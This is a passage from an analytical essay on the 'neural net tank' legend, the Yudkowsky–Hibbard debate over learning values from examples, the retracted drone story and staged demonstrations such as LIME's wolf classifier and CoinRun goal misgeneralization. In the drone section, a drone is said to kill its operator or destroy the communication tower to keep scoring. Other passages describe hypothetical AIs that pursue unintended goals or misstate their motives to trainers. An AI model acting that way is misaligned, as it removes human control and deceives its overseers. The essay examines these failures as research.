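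A learner needs a bias to choose among so many possible concepts, but that does not mean it will probably learn the wrong one. Nearly all the concepts that fit the training photographs sort other images in no recognizable pattern. If training had picked one of these at random, the network would almost certainly have failed the held-out test. It passed, so its bias must have excluded almost all of them.

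Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar objection in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were answering a different argument, that an AI is likely to scheme against its trainers because so many possible goals would lead it to do so. They pointed out that the same style of reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit.

Their objection shows that the number of concepts alone can't give a probability of failure. It does not remove the problem in the table above, where the danger came from one other simple concept that happened to match the labels. Judging how likely this is in practice requires knowing what a particular training method tends to learn.

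### From tanks to smiles

Yudkowsky's main example in *Magical Categories* has the same structure as the tank story. A system learns from three pictures labeled as smiles and eight labeled as something else, including frowns, cats, a boat and a car. It then becomes superintelligent and encounters eleven new things, including one human smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the original labels includes only the new human smile, while another also includes the molecular smiley faces. He argued that nothing in the data makes the first concept correct, because the correct concept depends on what the people who supplied the labels want.

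He also thought that "smile", as Hibbard was using it, was harder to teach than "tank". People can check whether a photograph shows a tank, but Hibbard needed a category that covered whatever a superintelligence ought to bring about. What belongs in that category depends on people's values, and they may have to work out what they value before they can classify a new kind of case.

Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. A machine could study pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether it would be murder to switch off her life support. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept alive in that condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

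This part of the argument goes beyond the tank story, in which the network's makers knew exactly what they wanted it to detect and could easily have taken the missing photographs. If Yudkowsky is right about values, some of the missing labels do not exist yet, so collecting examples more carefully would not supply them.

He added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be a disastrous goal, because a superintelligence trying to produce as many real smiles as possible could wire people's faces into permanent ones. The code would do exactly what its programmers intended, so by the chapter's definitions this would be a philosophical failure, and a better classifier would not prevent it.

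### What the story illustrates

The tank story illustrates the first four premises well. The fourth requires a network that passes its held-out test, so a case of plain overfitting would not have served Yudkowsky's purpose.

The story illustrates the fifth premise poorly. The Pentagon's photographs differed from the training set only in their weather, and the network had no part in producing them. Yudkowsky's superintelligence searches for whatever its classifier accepts and then makes more of it. The closest equivalent would be a tank detector that seeded clouds over the forest to get more positive results.

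None of the premises depends on whether the story is true. The first is arithmetic, and the second follows from it, because something other than the labels has to determine which concept the system learns. Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons are a real example of the third. The fourth is a matter of logic. The fifth is a forecast about machines far more capable than any tank detector, and proof that the Army's network existed would hardly change how likely it is.

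### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard replied to the draft chapter within two days, complaining that he had never proposed using neural networks like the Army's, so their failure did not count against his idea. Yudkowsky (2006) answered on 6 June, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that the story was only a vivid illustration of a problem with supervised learning in general.

Both men wrote about the network as if it had existed. Yudkowsky mentioned "the particular neural network the army was using", and Hibbard (2006) referred to "the US Army's primitive neural network experiments" in an email of 15 June under the same heading. Neither man mentioned in these emails the doubt that Yudkowsky recorded in his footnote.

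Hibbard argued more broadly that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, not a particular method. He counted evolution as an example, because survival and reproduction reinforce some mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce some theories. He had deliberately left the algorithm open, since nobody knew of one adequate for intelligence, and he thought it unfair to refute him with one that was obviously inadequate. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could escape any criticism this way. By the same standard, he wrote, he could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and dismiss the question of which program as an implementation issue.

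Both had a point about the burden of proof. Hibbard had not described any method that would avoid the problem, and his 2001 article did not warn readers about it. But an example of one method failing, even a true example, can't show that every method would fail.

Hibbard's best-known objection is that the smiley-face scenario is self-contradictory. In a summary of the dispute, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn this distinction. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person does.

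The contradiction disappears if the recognizer is separate from the rest of the machine, as it is in the 2001 proposal. There, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognize happiness, and programmers then hard-wire the result into more complex ones. Such a machine could become much better at planning while its recognizer stayed the same. It might be able to predict exactly how people would react to molecular smiley faces, but the fixed recognizer would still determine what it was rewarded for.

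Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject smiley faces if programmers include correctly labeled examples in the training set, but the programmers have to think of them first. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one kind of false smile that the programmers did not anticipate and that the machine can make with few resources.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Hibbard had confused telling images apart with classifying them. Telling a smiley face from a human face, or a picture of a tank from a picture of empty forest, only requires noticing that they differ, which a computer can do by comparing their pixels. Classifying them means deciding which differences matter for some purpose. Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* that an image has no extra bit to mark it as a positive example.

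He made the same point in June 2006 by reversing the tank story, in a passage that Hibbard quotes. Suppose the researchers had wanted a network to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, and had given it the same photographs with the same labels. A slightly different learning algorithm might have found the tanks instead. The researchers would have been dismayed that their network was so stupid, though in the original story they would have considered the same result a success.

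Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence does not help. He wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if it had learned from the same examples. This is right if the network has only the photographs and labels, since a tank detector and a cloud detector would both fit them perfectly. It does not follow for a network that has learned about tanks, armies and weather from other sources, because it could work out that an army is more likely to want a tank detector than a cloud detector.

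Hibbard answered that people agree about most classifications, and that a machine could learn this agreement. Almost everyone agrees on what is and isn't a human, and a molecular smiley face isn't one. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

He had already changed his proposal along these lines in 2004. One learning process would recognize people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognized would reinforce it. A second process would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Because the recognizer would keep learning, the new design no longer had the fixed part that made the 2001 proposal so vulnerable. By June 2006, Hibbard had repudiated the idea of hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build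 a superintelligence from the 2001 article.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the designs. The machine would now need to recognize agreement, which it would also have to learn from examples. He suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of with smiley faces. A footnote in his 2008 chapter mentions the revised proposal and cites Hibbard's criticism.

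The new design addressed part of the original criticism. While people could still correct the machine, they could teach it about smiley faces, speakers and anything else they noticed, even after training. But the design didn't resolve the worry that a machine could be powerful enough to control the correction itself. Hibbard's condition that the machine be rewarded for agreeing with humans has to hold even then, and he did not explain how to ensure that.

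Hibbard had written about a machine that could "recognize" human emotions as accurately as any person. Yudkowsky suggested writing instead that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed. They still disagreed about whether intelligence would be enough for a machine to do this.

### Do language models answer the argument?

Language models have since learned much of the human consensus that Hibbard described. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and further training teaches them to follow instructions and answer questions. They can easily explain why a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would not be a happy place.

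Language models also weaken the comparison with the tank detector. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would classify new cases as people wished only if it started with information that the new cases did not contain. The labeled examples were supposed to supply this information, but he warned that the AI might interpret them wrongly. A language model gets much more of this information from what people have written about tanks, smiles and happiness. Its users can also name the category they want, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a hundred photographs.

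Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in October 2023 that this should make people more optimistic. His LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addressed Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. Barnett accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. His claim concerned a different problem they had also called difficult, that of specifying a function that people can consult to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

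Understanding human values would not be enough to solve that problem, because a machine could understand them and still lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant. Barnett concluded that it could judge outcomes nearly as well as a person. If MIRI had thought such a model would be hard to build, its researchers should now think that alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was somewhat easier than they had believed.

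Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting a concept into an AI's model of the world is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI's arguments had been about preferences. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same distinction ten years earlier in the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On this view, GPT-4's good answers show that it can predict what people approve of, as any superintelligence could, but reveal little about what a more powerful successor would try to achieve.

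The older texts support both sides. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from smiles, and the 2008 chapter describes the difficulty as writing code "that cares if we have written the wrong code". He was distinguishing knowing from caring long before large language models existed. But in *Magical Categories* he wrote that people "underestimate the difficulty of inducing the concept from training data". He called the real problem one of communication, since no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good".

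Yudkowsky could treat learning a concept and giving a machine a goal as one problem because Hibbard's 2001 design combined them. The learned classifier was the source of the machine's values, so any mistake in the concept was also a mistake in the goal. A language model, however, can have a good concept of happiness without having happiness as its goal. The success of language models is therefore much weaker evidence about goals than about concepts. It is strong evidence that ordinary human concepts can be learned from data, as Hibbard said, and Barnett is right that this removes one of the difficulties in *Magical Categories*.

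Barnett's argument suggests using a language model's judgment as the goal of a more powerful system. But a judge that is reliable on ordinary cases may not be reliable on the cases that a powerful search turns up. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, and a judge recognizes every excellent plan but also mistakes one in 10,000 of the others for excellent. The judge is right about 99.99% of plans. Yet a system that searched a million plans would find about one that was excellent and about 100 that only seemed so. If it chose among them at random, it would choose wrongly about 99% of the time.

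These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A second judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would reduce the expected number of false positives from 100 to 0.01. But two language models with similar training would probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A system that considered only the kinds of plans people normally make would also encounter fewer of the judge's errors. The danger is greatest for a machine that searches very widely for whatever scores highest, which is the sort Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

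Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument about goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not give its makers control over what it ends up wanting, even if it fully understands what they wanted.

In this form the argument still has the structure of the tank story, with motives in place of concepts. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants its trainers' approval would behave identically whenever helping people earns approval. If the training data contains only such cases, it fits both models equally well, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Asking the model about its values would not reveal its motive either, because a model that understood what people wanted to hear could give the same answer in both cases.

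## Whether an unverified story may carry an argument

The best defense of telling the tank story is that Yudkowsky's argument has the same premises whether or not the Army ever trained a tank detector. If everyone recognizes the story as a parable, it only illustrates a point that holds without it. Fraser relied on this defense in 1998 when he wrote that the story's truth didn't really matter. David Gerhard did much the same in a 2003 technical report, calling the story "probably apocryphal" but adding that it described a real difficulty with neural networks.

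The defense suits Henderson and Rothe's *Picasso* (2017), which presents a tool for seeing which parts of an image a neural network responds to. They introduced the tool with Yudkowsky's version of the story and warned that it may be apocryphal. Then they tried the tool with a well-known image classifier on a real photograph of a tank. Covering the sky made little difference, but covering parts of the treads made the classifier far less certain that the picture showed a tank. They used the story to show why someone might want such a tool, but everything they reported about how it works comes from the photograph.

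Fraser's use of the story is harder to defend. He thought it illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks, which he took to be that one with more than a few dozen neurons is virtually impossible to analyze. That is a claim about real networks, and the story is nearly all the support he gave for it. Null and Lobur drew the same conclusion in their textbook and lowered the limit to 10 or 20 neurons. Even if the story were true, it would be poor support for either number, because someone in the story works out what the network had learned.

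A reader can test whether an argument depends on the story by removing it. This would take most of the evidence from Fraser's argument but only an illustration from Yudkowsky's.

It is also unclear how well the story teaches its lesson. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, found that an insect classifier from one of his projects relied on something irrelevant in the photographs. He was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He apparently knew the story and made the mistake anyway, though the story may have helped him recognize it.

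### How much the story should change anyone's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence *E* would be if a hypothesis *H* were true with how probable it would be if *H* were false:

likelihood ratio = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

Multiplying the odds on *H* before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose someone puts the odds that the Army's network failed as described at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a story this entertaining had a 60% chance of reaching that person whether it happened or somebody made it up. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so hearing the story leaves the odds at 1 to 4. A signed report from one of the engineers would be much stronger evidence. If such a report had a 30% chance of turning up after a real failure and a 0.3% chance otherwise, the ratio would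 be 100, and the odds would rise to 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

The likelihood ratio for a rumor is probably a little above 1, because real events do start stories. If it were 1.2, the combined ratio for twenty people who had each learned of the failure independently would be 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38. If they had copied one another, it would still be only 1.2, and the versions in Branwen's collection look much more like copies. The failed searches for a first-hand report count somewhat against the story.

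The discussion so far covers only whether the event happened. People also use the story to argue that AI systems in general can fail this way, that they often do, and that such failures will matter for powerful systems.

The story adds almost no support to the claim that such failures can happen, because better evidence already establishes it, including some that involves tanks. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Researchers have used MSTAR as a benchmark for more than 25 years, and neural networks now identify about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time,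 compared with 10% for guessing.

This shows that the ground in MSTAR images can reveal which vehicle is present, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it. Shaya found better evidence of reliance in a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles. A network trained on whole images from two simple scenes was right 22.8% of the time in new scenes, while one that saw only the vehicles was right 30.8%. The background must therefore have misled the first network. But it explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, since both networks had scored about 95% or more on the scenes they trained on.

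Even a true story would be almost no evidence that such failures happen often. Suppose engineers have carried out 2,000 projects like the Army's, and that the projects fail independently. If one project in five fails this way, at least one failure is practically certain. If only one in 500 does, the probability of at least one failure is still 1 − 0.998<sup>2000</sup>, or about 98%.

| What someone learns | Probability if 1 in 5 fail | Probability if 1 in 500 fail | Likelihood ratio |
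|---|---|---|---|
| The story is going around, true or not | about the same | about the same | about 1 |
| At least one of the 2,000 projects failed | nearly 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| One project, picked at random, failed | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |

A randomly picked case is much better evidence than one chosen for its outcome. People tell the tank story because the network failed, while hardly anyone mentions the Philco tank detector, whose builders reported that it worked.

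The story is even weaker evidence that such failures will matter for powerful AI. An amusing tale about a useless Army program would spread equally well whether or not the same fault would be dangerous in a superintelligence, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1.

### Branwen's reasons for dropping the story

Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that people should stop telling the story, even as a "noble lie", partly because it teaches nothing about how common or serious dataset bias is. The table supports this complaint, but a true story that people retell because it describes a failure has the same problem, so replacing the legend with one documented case would not solve it.

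Branwen also thinks that the field should hold itself to higher standards because fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk, where somebody always mentions the *Terminator* films. Readers who discover that one of a writer's examples is a legend have reason to doubt the others, including those they cannot check. This is a strong reason not to tell the story as fact. It is a weaker reason not to tell it as Rugg does, because he first tells readers that it is "probably an urban legend".

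Writers lose little by giving up a legend if its lesson is true. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* is about a US Surgeon General of the 1960s whom many writers have quoted as dismissing infectious disease as a problem of the past. He never promoted that view. The quotation grew out of second-hand memories of a speech and unfairly damaged his reputation. But others, including a Nobel laureate and a medical school dean, did express the belief in sources that anyone can check, so writers can cite those sources to make the same point.

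Another of Branwen's reasons, and a sound one, is that people who build diagnostic tools need real test cases. In *Picasso*, Henderson and Rothe used a photograph to demonstrate their tool on a classifier that recognized tanks properly, which leaves open whether the tool would have exposed one that didn't. A suitable test case can be made deliberately, though. To test LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions, its developers trained a bad classifier on purpose, and others have since retold that experiment as an accident.

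Branwen also fears that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys and that their failures are easy to diagnose and sometimes funny. In Minsky's version, the researchers find the fault within hours, but in Fraser's, nobody can explain the bad results for a long time. In nearly all versions, though, the network fails a test completely, so it is obvious that something has gone wrong.

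Real faults can be much harder to notice. Shaya compared an ordinary network with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images, which might have taught it to rely more on the vehicles. Both scored 99.1% on the standard MSTAR test. On images with the vehicle removed, the radar-trained network scored 79.2%, about six points higher than the other. It had become better at using the background, which the standard test did not reveal.

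Branwen considers dataset bias less worrying because it tends to correct itself. A system in use makes mistakes, and these become new training examples. But this happens only if someone notices and labels the mistakes. A tank detector that misses a tank in sunshine leaves no record of the mistake unless someone finds the tank another way.

### How warnings get lost

The story can be defended as a parable only if readers know that it is one. A little under half the versions that Branwen quotes call it a legend, a parable or possibly apocryphal. These warnings did not steadily disappear over time. Hubert Dreyfus dropped his within a year, but Whitby called the story an urban myth in 2012. That same year, Dennis Polis told it as fact in a book about God and science, using it as evidence that neural network training is mindless.

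Even when a retelling keeps the warning that the story may be untrue, the warning may not have much effect, as the AI Incident Database shows. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* describes incidents as failures "experienced in the real world", and the tank failure is not known to have happened. The database still lists it as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, in an entry McGregor edited. The entry's description calls the story "potentially apocryphal", but most of its data fields have no place to record that doubt.

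The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks that date as not estimated. The only related event in Branwen's collection for that day is a comment by Thom Blake, who called the story "probably apocryphal" and had been unable to track it down. The entry lists the US Government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim. An automated system classified the failure as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although a network that detects clouds has no goals of that kind. The description includes a warning, but anyone who counts the database's incidents by year or type will still count this one as real.

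Besides Branwen's essay, the entry lists two reports. One is a forum post about AI disaster stories, but the database quotes a different story from it, about a simulated space mission. The other is a 2022 note by the AI Incident Database's own editors, who named Incident 29 as a candidate for removal because it "may be apocryphal". In the same note, they downgraded an entry about a newspaper column in which the language model GPT-3 threatened to destroy humankind, partly because human editors had manipulated the model to exaggerate the harm. Incident 29 was still on the list in 2026.

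The database thus lists an essay that disputes the event as a report of the event. Academic authors often do the same. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cite one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behavior when they know they are being observed. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real and only 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critique as if it supported the effect. Researchers convinced by a critique may stop mentioning the effect, so these figures are better evidence of what gets published than of what researchers believe.

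Careless citation can also make hearsay look like fact. The best-known example comes from Rekdal's 2014 paper *Academic urban legends*, and the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) also retraces it step by step. In 1995 K. Sune Larsson wrote in a medical journal that people believed spinach was rich in iron because a misplaced decimal point had made its iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by Hamblin in the *British Medical Journal*. But Hamblin had given no source, names or dates, and no known document shows that anyone misplaced the decimal point.

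An author who finds the claim in Larsson can cite Larsson alone, which hides that it came from Hamblin. Citing Hamblin without reading him falsely implies that the author checked the source. Adding several recent books and articles looks even more convincing, although they all rely on the same sentence by Hamblin. The wording "Hamblin, cited in Larsson" is honest but leaves the claim unchecked. Eventually some authors gave no source at all, as if the misplaced decimal point were common knowledge.

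Larsson's article was itself about how inadequate citation spreads false data. Its conclusion about spinach was sound, since spinach has little more iron than other green vegetables and contains substances that hinder iron absorption. As with the decimal point story, people had less reason to check the tank story because its lesson was true.

Numbers can spread in the same way. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it. They found 76 academic articles that repeated the estimate, some with the number or its context changed. Other authors had cited those 76 articles 4,125 times in all.

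A modest error rate can make long chains unreliable. *Telephone Games*, which follows a similar chain in psychology, cites a check of 3,347 claims attributed to earlier research, 9.5% of which completely mischaracterized the findings. If every link in a chain independently carried that risk, a finding's chance of surviving five links would be 0.905<sup>5</sup>, or about 61%.

### The drone that attacked its operator

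A more recent military story spread much faster than the tank story, and its source soon corrected it. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's report, quoted by the defense news site The War Zone (2023), he described a simulated mission in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone got points for destroying sites, so when the operator forbade an attack, it killed the operator. Hamilton said that "we" then trained the system to lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

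Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog on 1 June, and The Irish Times (2023) wrote the next day that a drone had reportedly killed its operator in a test. That day the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that, by his account, the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told reporters that the service had run no such simulation and that his comments "were meant to be anecdotal", according to Navy Times (2023).

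Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize the outcome was plausible. Fraser defended the tank story in a similar way, but he told his readers at once that it might not be true. Hamilton's audience heard an officer in charge of AI testing describe what "we" had trained, which would normally be strong evidence that it happened. After the correction, his account was evidence only that he found the outcome plausible.

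The correction to the drone story came quickly because reporters knew who had told it and could ask him. Willison put an update under his quotation, so his readers see both. The tank story had no named researchers to ask. The two stories also describe different faults. The tank network had a sound objective but biased data, whereas the drone had a badly chosen objective, which Branwen considers the more serious problem.

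Hamilton was partly right that the argument does not need an experiment. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator would forbid attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys gets 60 points. If it kills the operator and then destroys every site, it gets 100, or 70 if killing the operator carries a 30-point penalty. If it destroys the tower instead, it avoids the penalty and gets 100.

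Killing the operator or cutting off communication helps the drone earn points only if it may attack whenever nobody has told it not to. If it needs permission for each attack, doing either leaves it with no way to earn points. Hamilton described an operator who sometimes said yes and sometimes no, which fits either rule. A drone that learned by trial and error would also have to attack the operator at least once in training to discover that this led to more points, and the simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy. Anyone who had built the simulation would have had to decide all of this.

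## Demonstrations staged to produce the failure

In a staged demonstration, researchers deliberately create the conditions for a model to learn the wrong thing and report what happens, rather than waiting for an accident. Their report is first-hand and others can repeat the work, so these demonstrations avoid the tank story's main weakness.

A fault like the one in the tank story does harm only if the collected data contain a misleading pattern, training produces a model that relies on it, and nobody notices before people use the model. A staged demonstration can show how readily a model comes to rely on such a pattern, or how easily people notice that it has, but it can't show how often such patterns occur, because the researchers supply the pattern themselves.

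### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) staged the best-known demonstration that used photographs. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people who saw explanations of its decisions would recognize that it was bad. They picked its 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies by hand, so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

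They turned each photograph into numbers by running it through Inception, a neural network Google had already trained to recognize objects, and taking the output of an early layer. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. On 60 more photographs, this classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

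"Why Should I Trust You?" reports that its authors "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to test whether people looking at it would notice the problem. Their other choices also made snow easy to learn. Early layers of such networks respond mostly to edges, colors and textures, and 20 examples are very few for learning how a wolf's face differs from a husky's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how readily a more carefully trained model would have relied on the snow.

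### How LIME explains a decision

The explanations came from LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which the same paper introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier, only the ability to run it. For one photograph that the classifier has labeled "wolf", it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighboring pixels, such as a stretch of snow or part of the animal's back.
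2. Make many copies of the photograph, and gray out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it assigns to "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is more like the original.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible, using only a small number of patches.
6. Show the user the patches that raise the probability of "wolf" the most.

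The formula in step 5 is a weighted sum, *g*(*z*′) = *w* · *z*′, where *z*′ lists a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each gray one. If *x* is the original photograph, *z* a copy and *f*(*z*) the classifier's probability for that copy, LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimize

Σ exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *D* measures how different the copy is from the original, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as that difference grows.

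Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Animal and snow | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.85 |
| Animal only | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 |

The formula 0.85 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four rows exactly. LIME would highlight the snow, and the user could infer that the classifier would call almost anything in that scene a wolf.

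A LIME explanation describes the classifier's behavior only on pictures close to the original, and only in terms of patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME cannot explain that label because no particular patch is responsible for it.

The fault in the tank story would cause the same difficulty. If a network responded to average brightness, graying out a dark patch would brighten the picture and make "tank" less likely, so LIME would highlight the darkest patches. In a gloomy photograph, one of these might be the tank itself, and the user would be falsely reassured that the network had recognized it.

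### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier had labeled eight correctly, but had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf.

The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

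| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations very probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing them. Being asked the same questions again may have led some students to suspect a problem. All the students also judged a bad classifier, so the experiment did not test whether the explanations would have reduced their trust in a good one.

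The result is good evidence that people with some training can spot a visible, planted fault when they see explanations, but it provides no evidence about how often classifiers learn to detect snow when nobody has arranged the photographs.

### Retold as an accident

By June 2017, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk had described the experiment as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his essay on data science, which says that a neural network should have learned to tell dogs from wolves but learned to tell grass from snow instead. "Obviously, the network learned incorrectly", he wrote, but the researchers had deliberately set it up to learn this. Branwen thinks Nikolaychuk misremembered the experiment, and jokes that in 25 years students may hear about a network that ecologists once trained to count wolves.

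Specialists also leave out that the fault was planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, write that the experiment showed "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background". Readers would naturally take this to mean that Google's network had the fault, but the fault was in a small model that the experimenters had fitted to 20 pictures.

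Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the choice of photographs was intentional. But their table of examples lists the wolf classifier beside medical classifiers whose faults were unintentional, without marking the difference.

The way speakers present the case may contribute. Singh's slides for a talk, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show the classifier's answers with the remark "Only 1 mistake!" and then mention the snow. Listeners will probably remember the surprise better than who chose the photographs. Unlike the tank story, though, this one has a source, so anyone who doubts a retelling can look up what the researchers did.

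### When nobody suspects the fault

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations still help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class of images in training sets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs.

They then checked that the planted feature had worked by adding it to images that a model had not assigned to that class. The model counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature. They therefore knew which models relied on the feature, which is the advantage of staging a fault.

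Their tests covered three kinds of explanation, but not LIME. Pixel methods such as SmoothGrad highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. TCAV measures how much a decision depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions pick out the training examples that most affected the output.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features. These were the median ratings:

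| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV decided against the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't already know about the spurious feature. This is a little harsh, because even without a warning, users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. Still, their median rating of 3 for the faulty model is the middle of the scale and would not keep it out of use.

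The pixel methods also gave false alarms. The researchers measured how closely each method's highlighting matched the planted tag, where 1 is a perfect match. On dog photographs, the four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and between 0.73 and 0.81 for one that ignored it, so a person could learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether the model was using it.

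The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had an easier task, because snow is large and visible and two obvious mistakes pointed to it. Of the 27 students, 12 had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The blurred background was much harder to find, and TCAV had trouble detecting it even when the researchers tested for it directly.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanation methods may detect spurious features that nobody suspects. It proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods of every type do this. A good score would mean that the explanations contain the information needed to detect such a feature, but a person looking at them could still miss it.

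### The coin at the end of the level

The AI risk essays were about machines that act on goals, whereas a classifier only attaches labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues staged a comparable failure in agents, which are programs that choose actions. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

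Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

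The trained agents still dodged obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points throughout training, so the reward did not favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal the designer did not intend, even though the training reward was correct.

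An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins mostly by accident.

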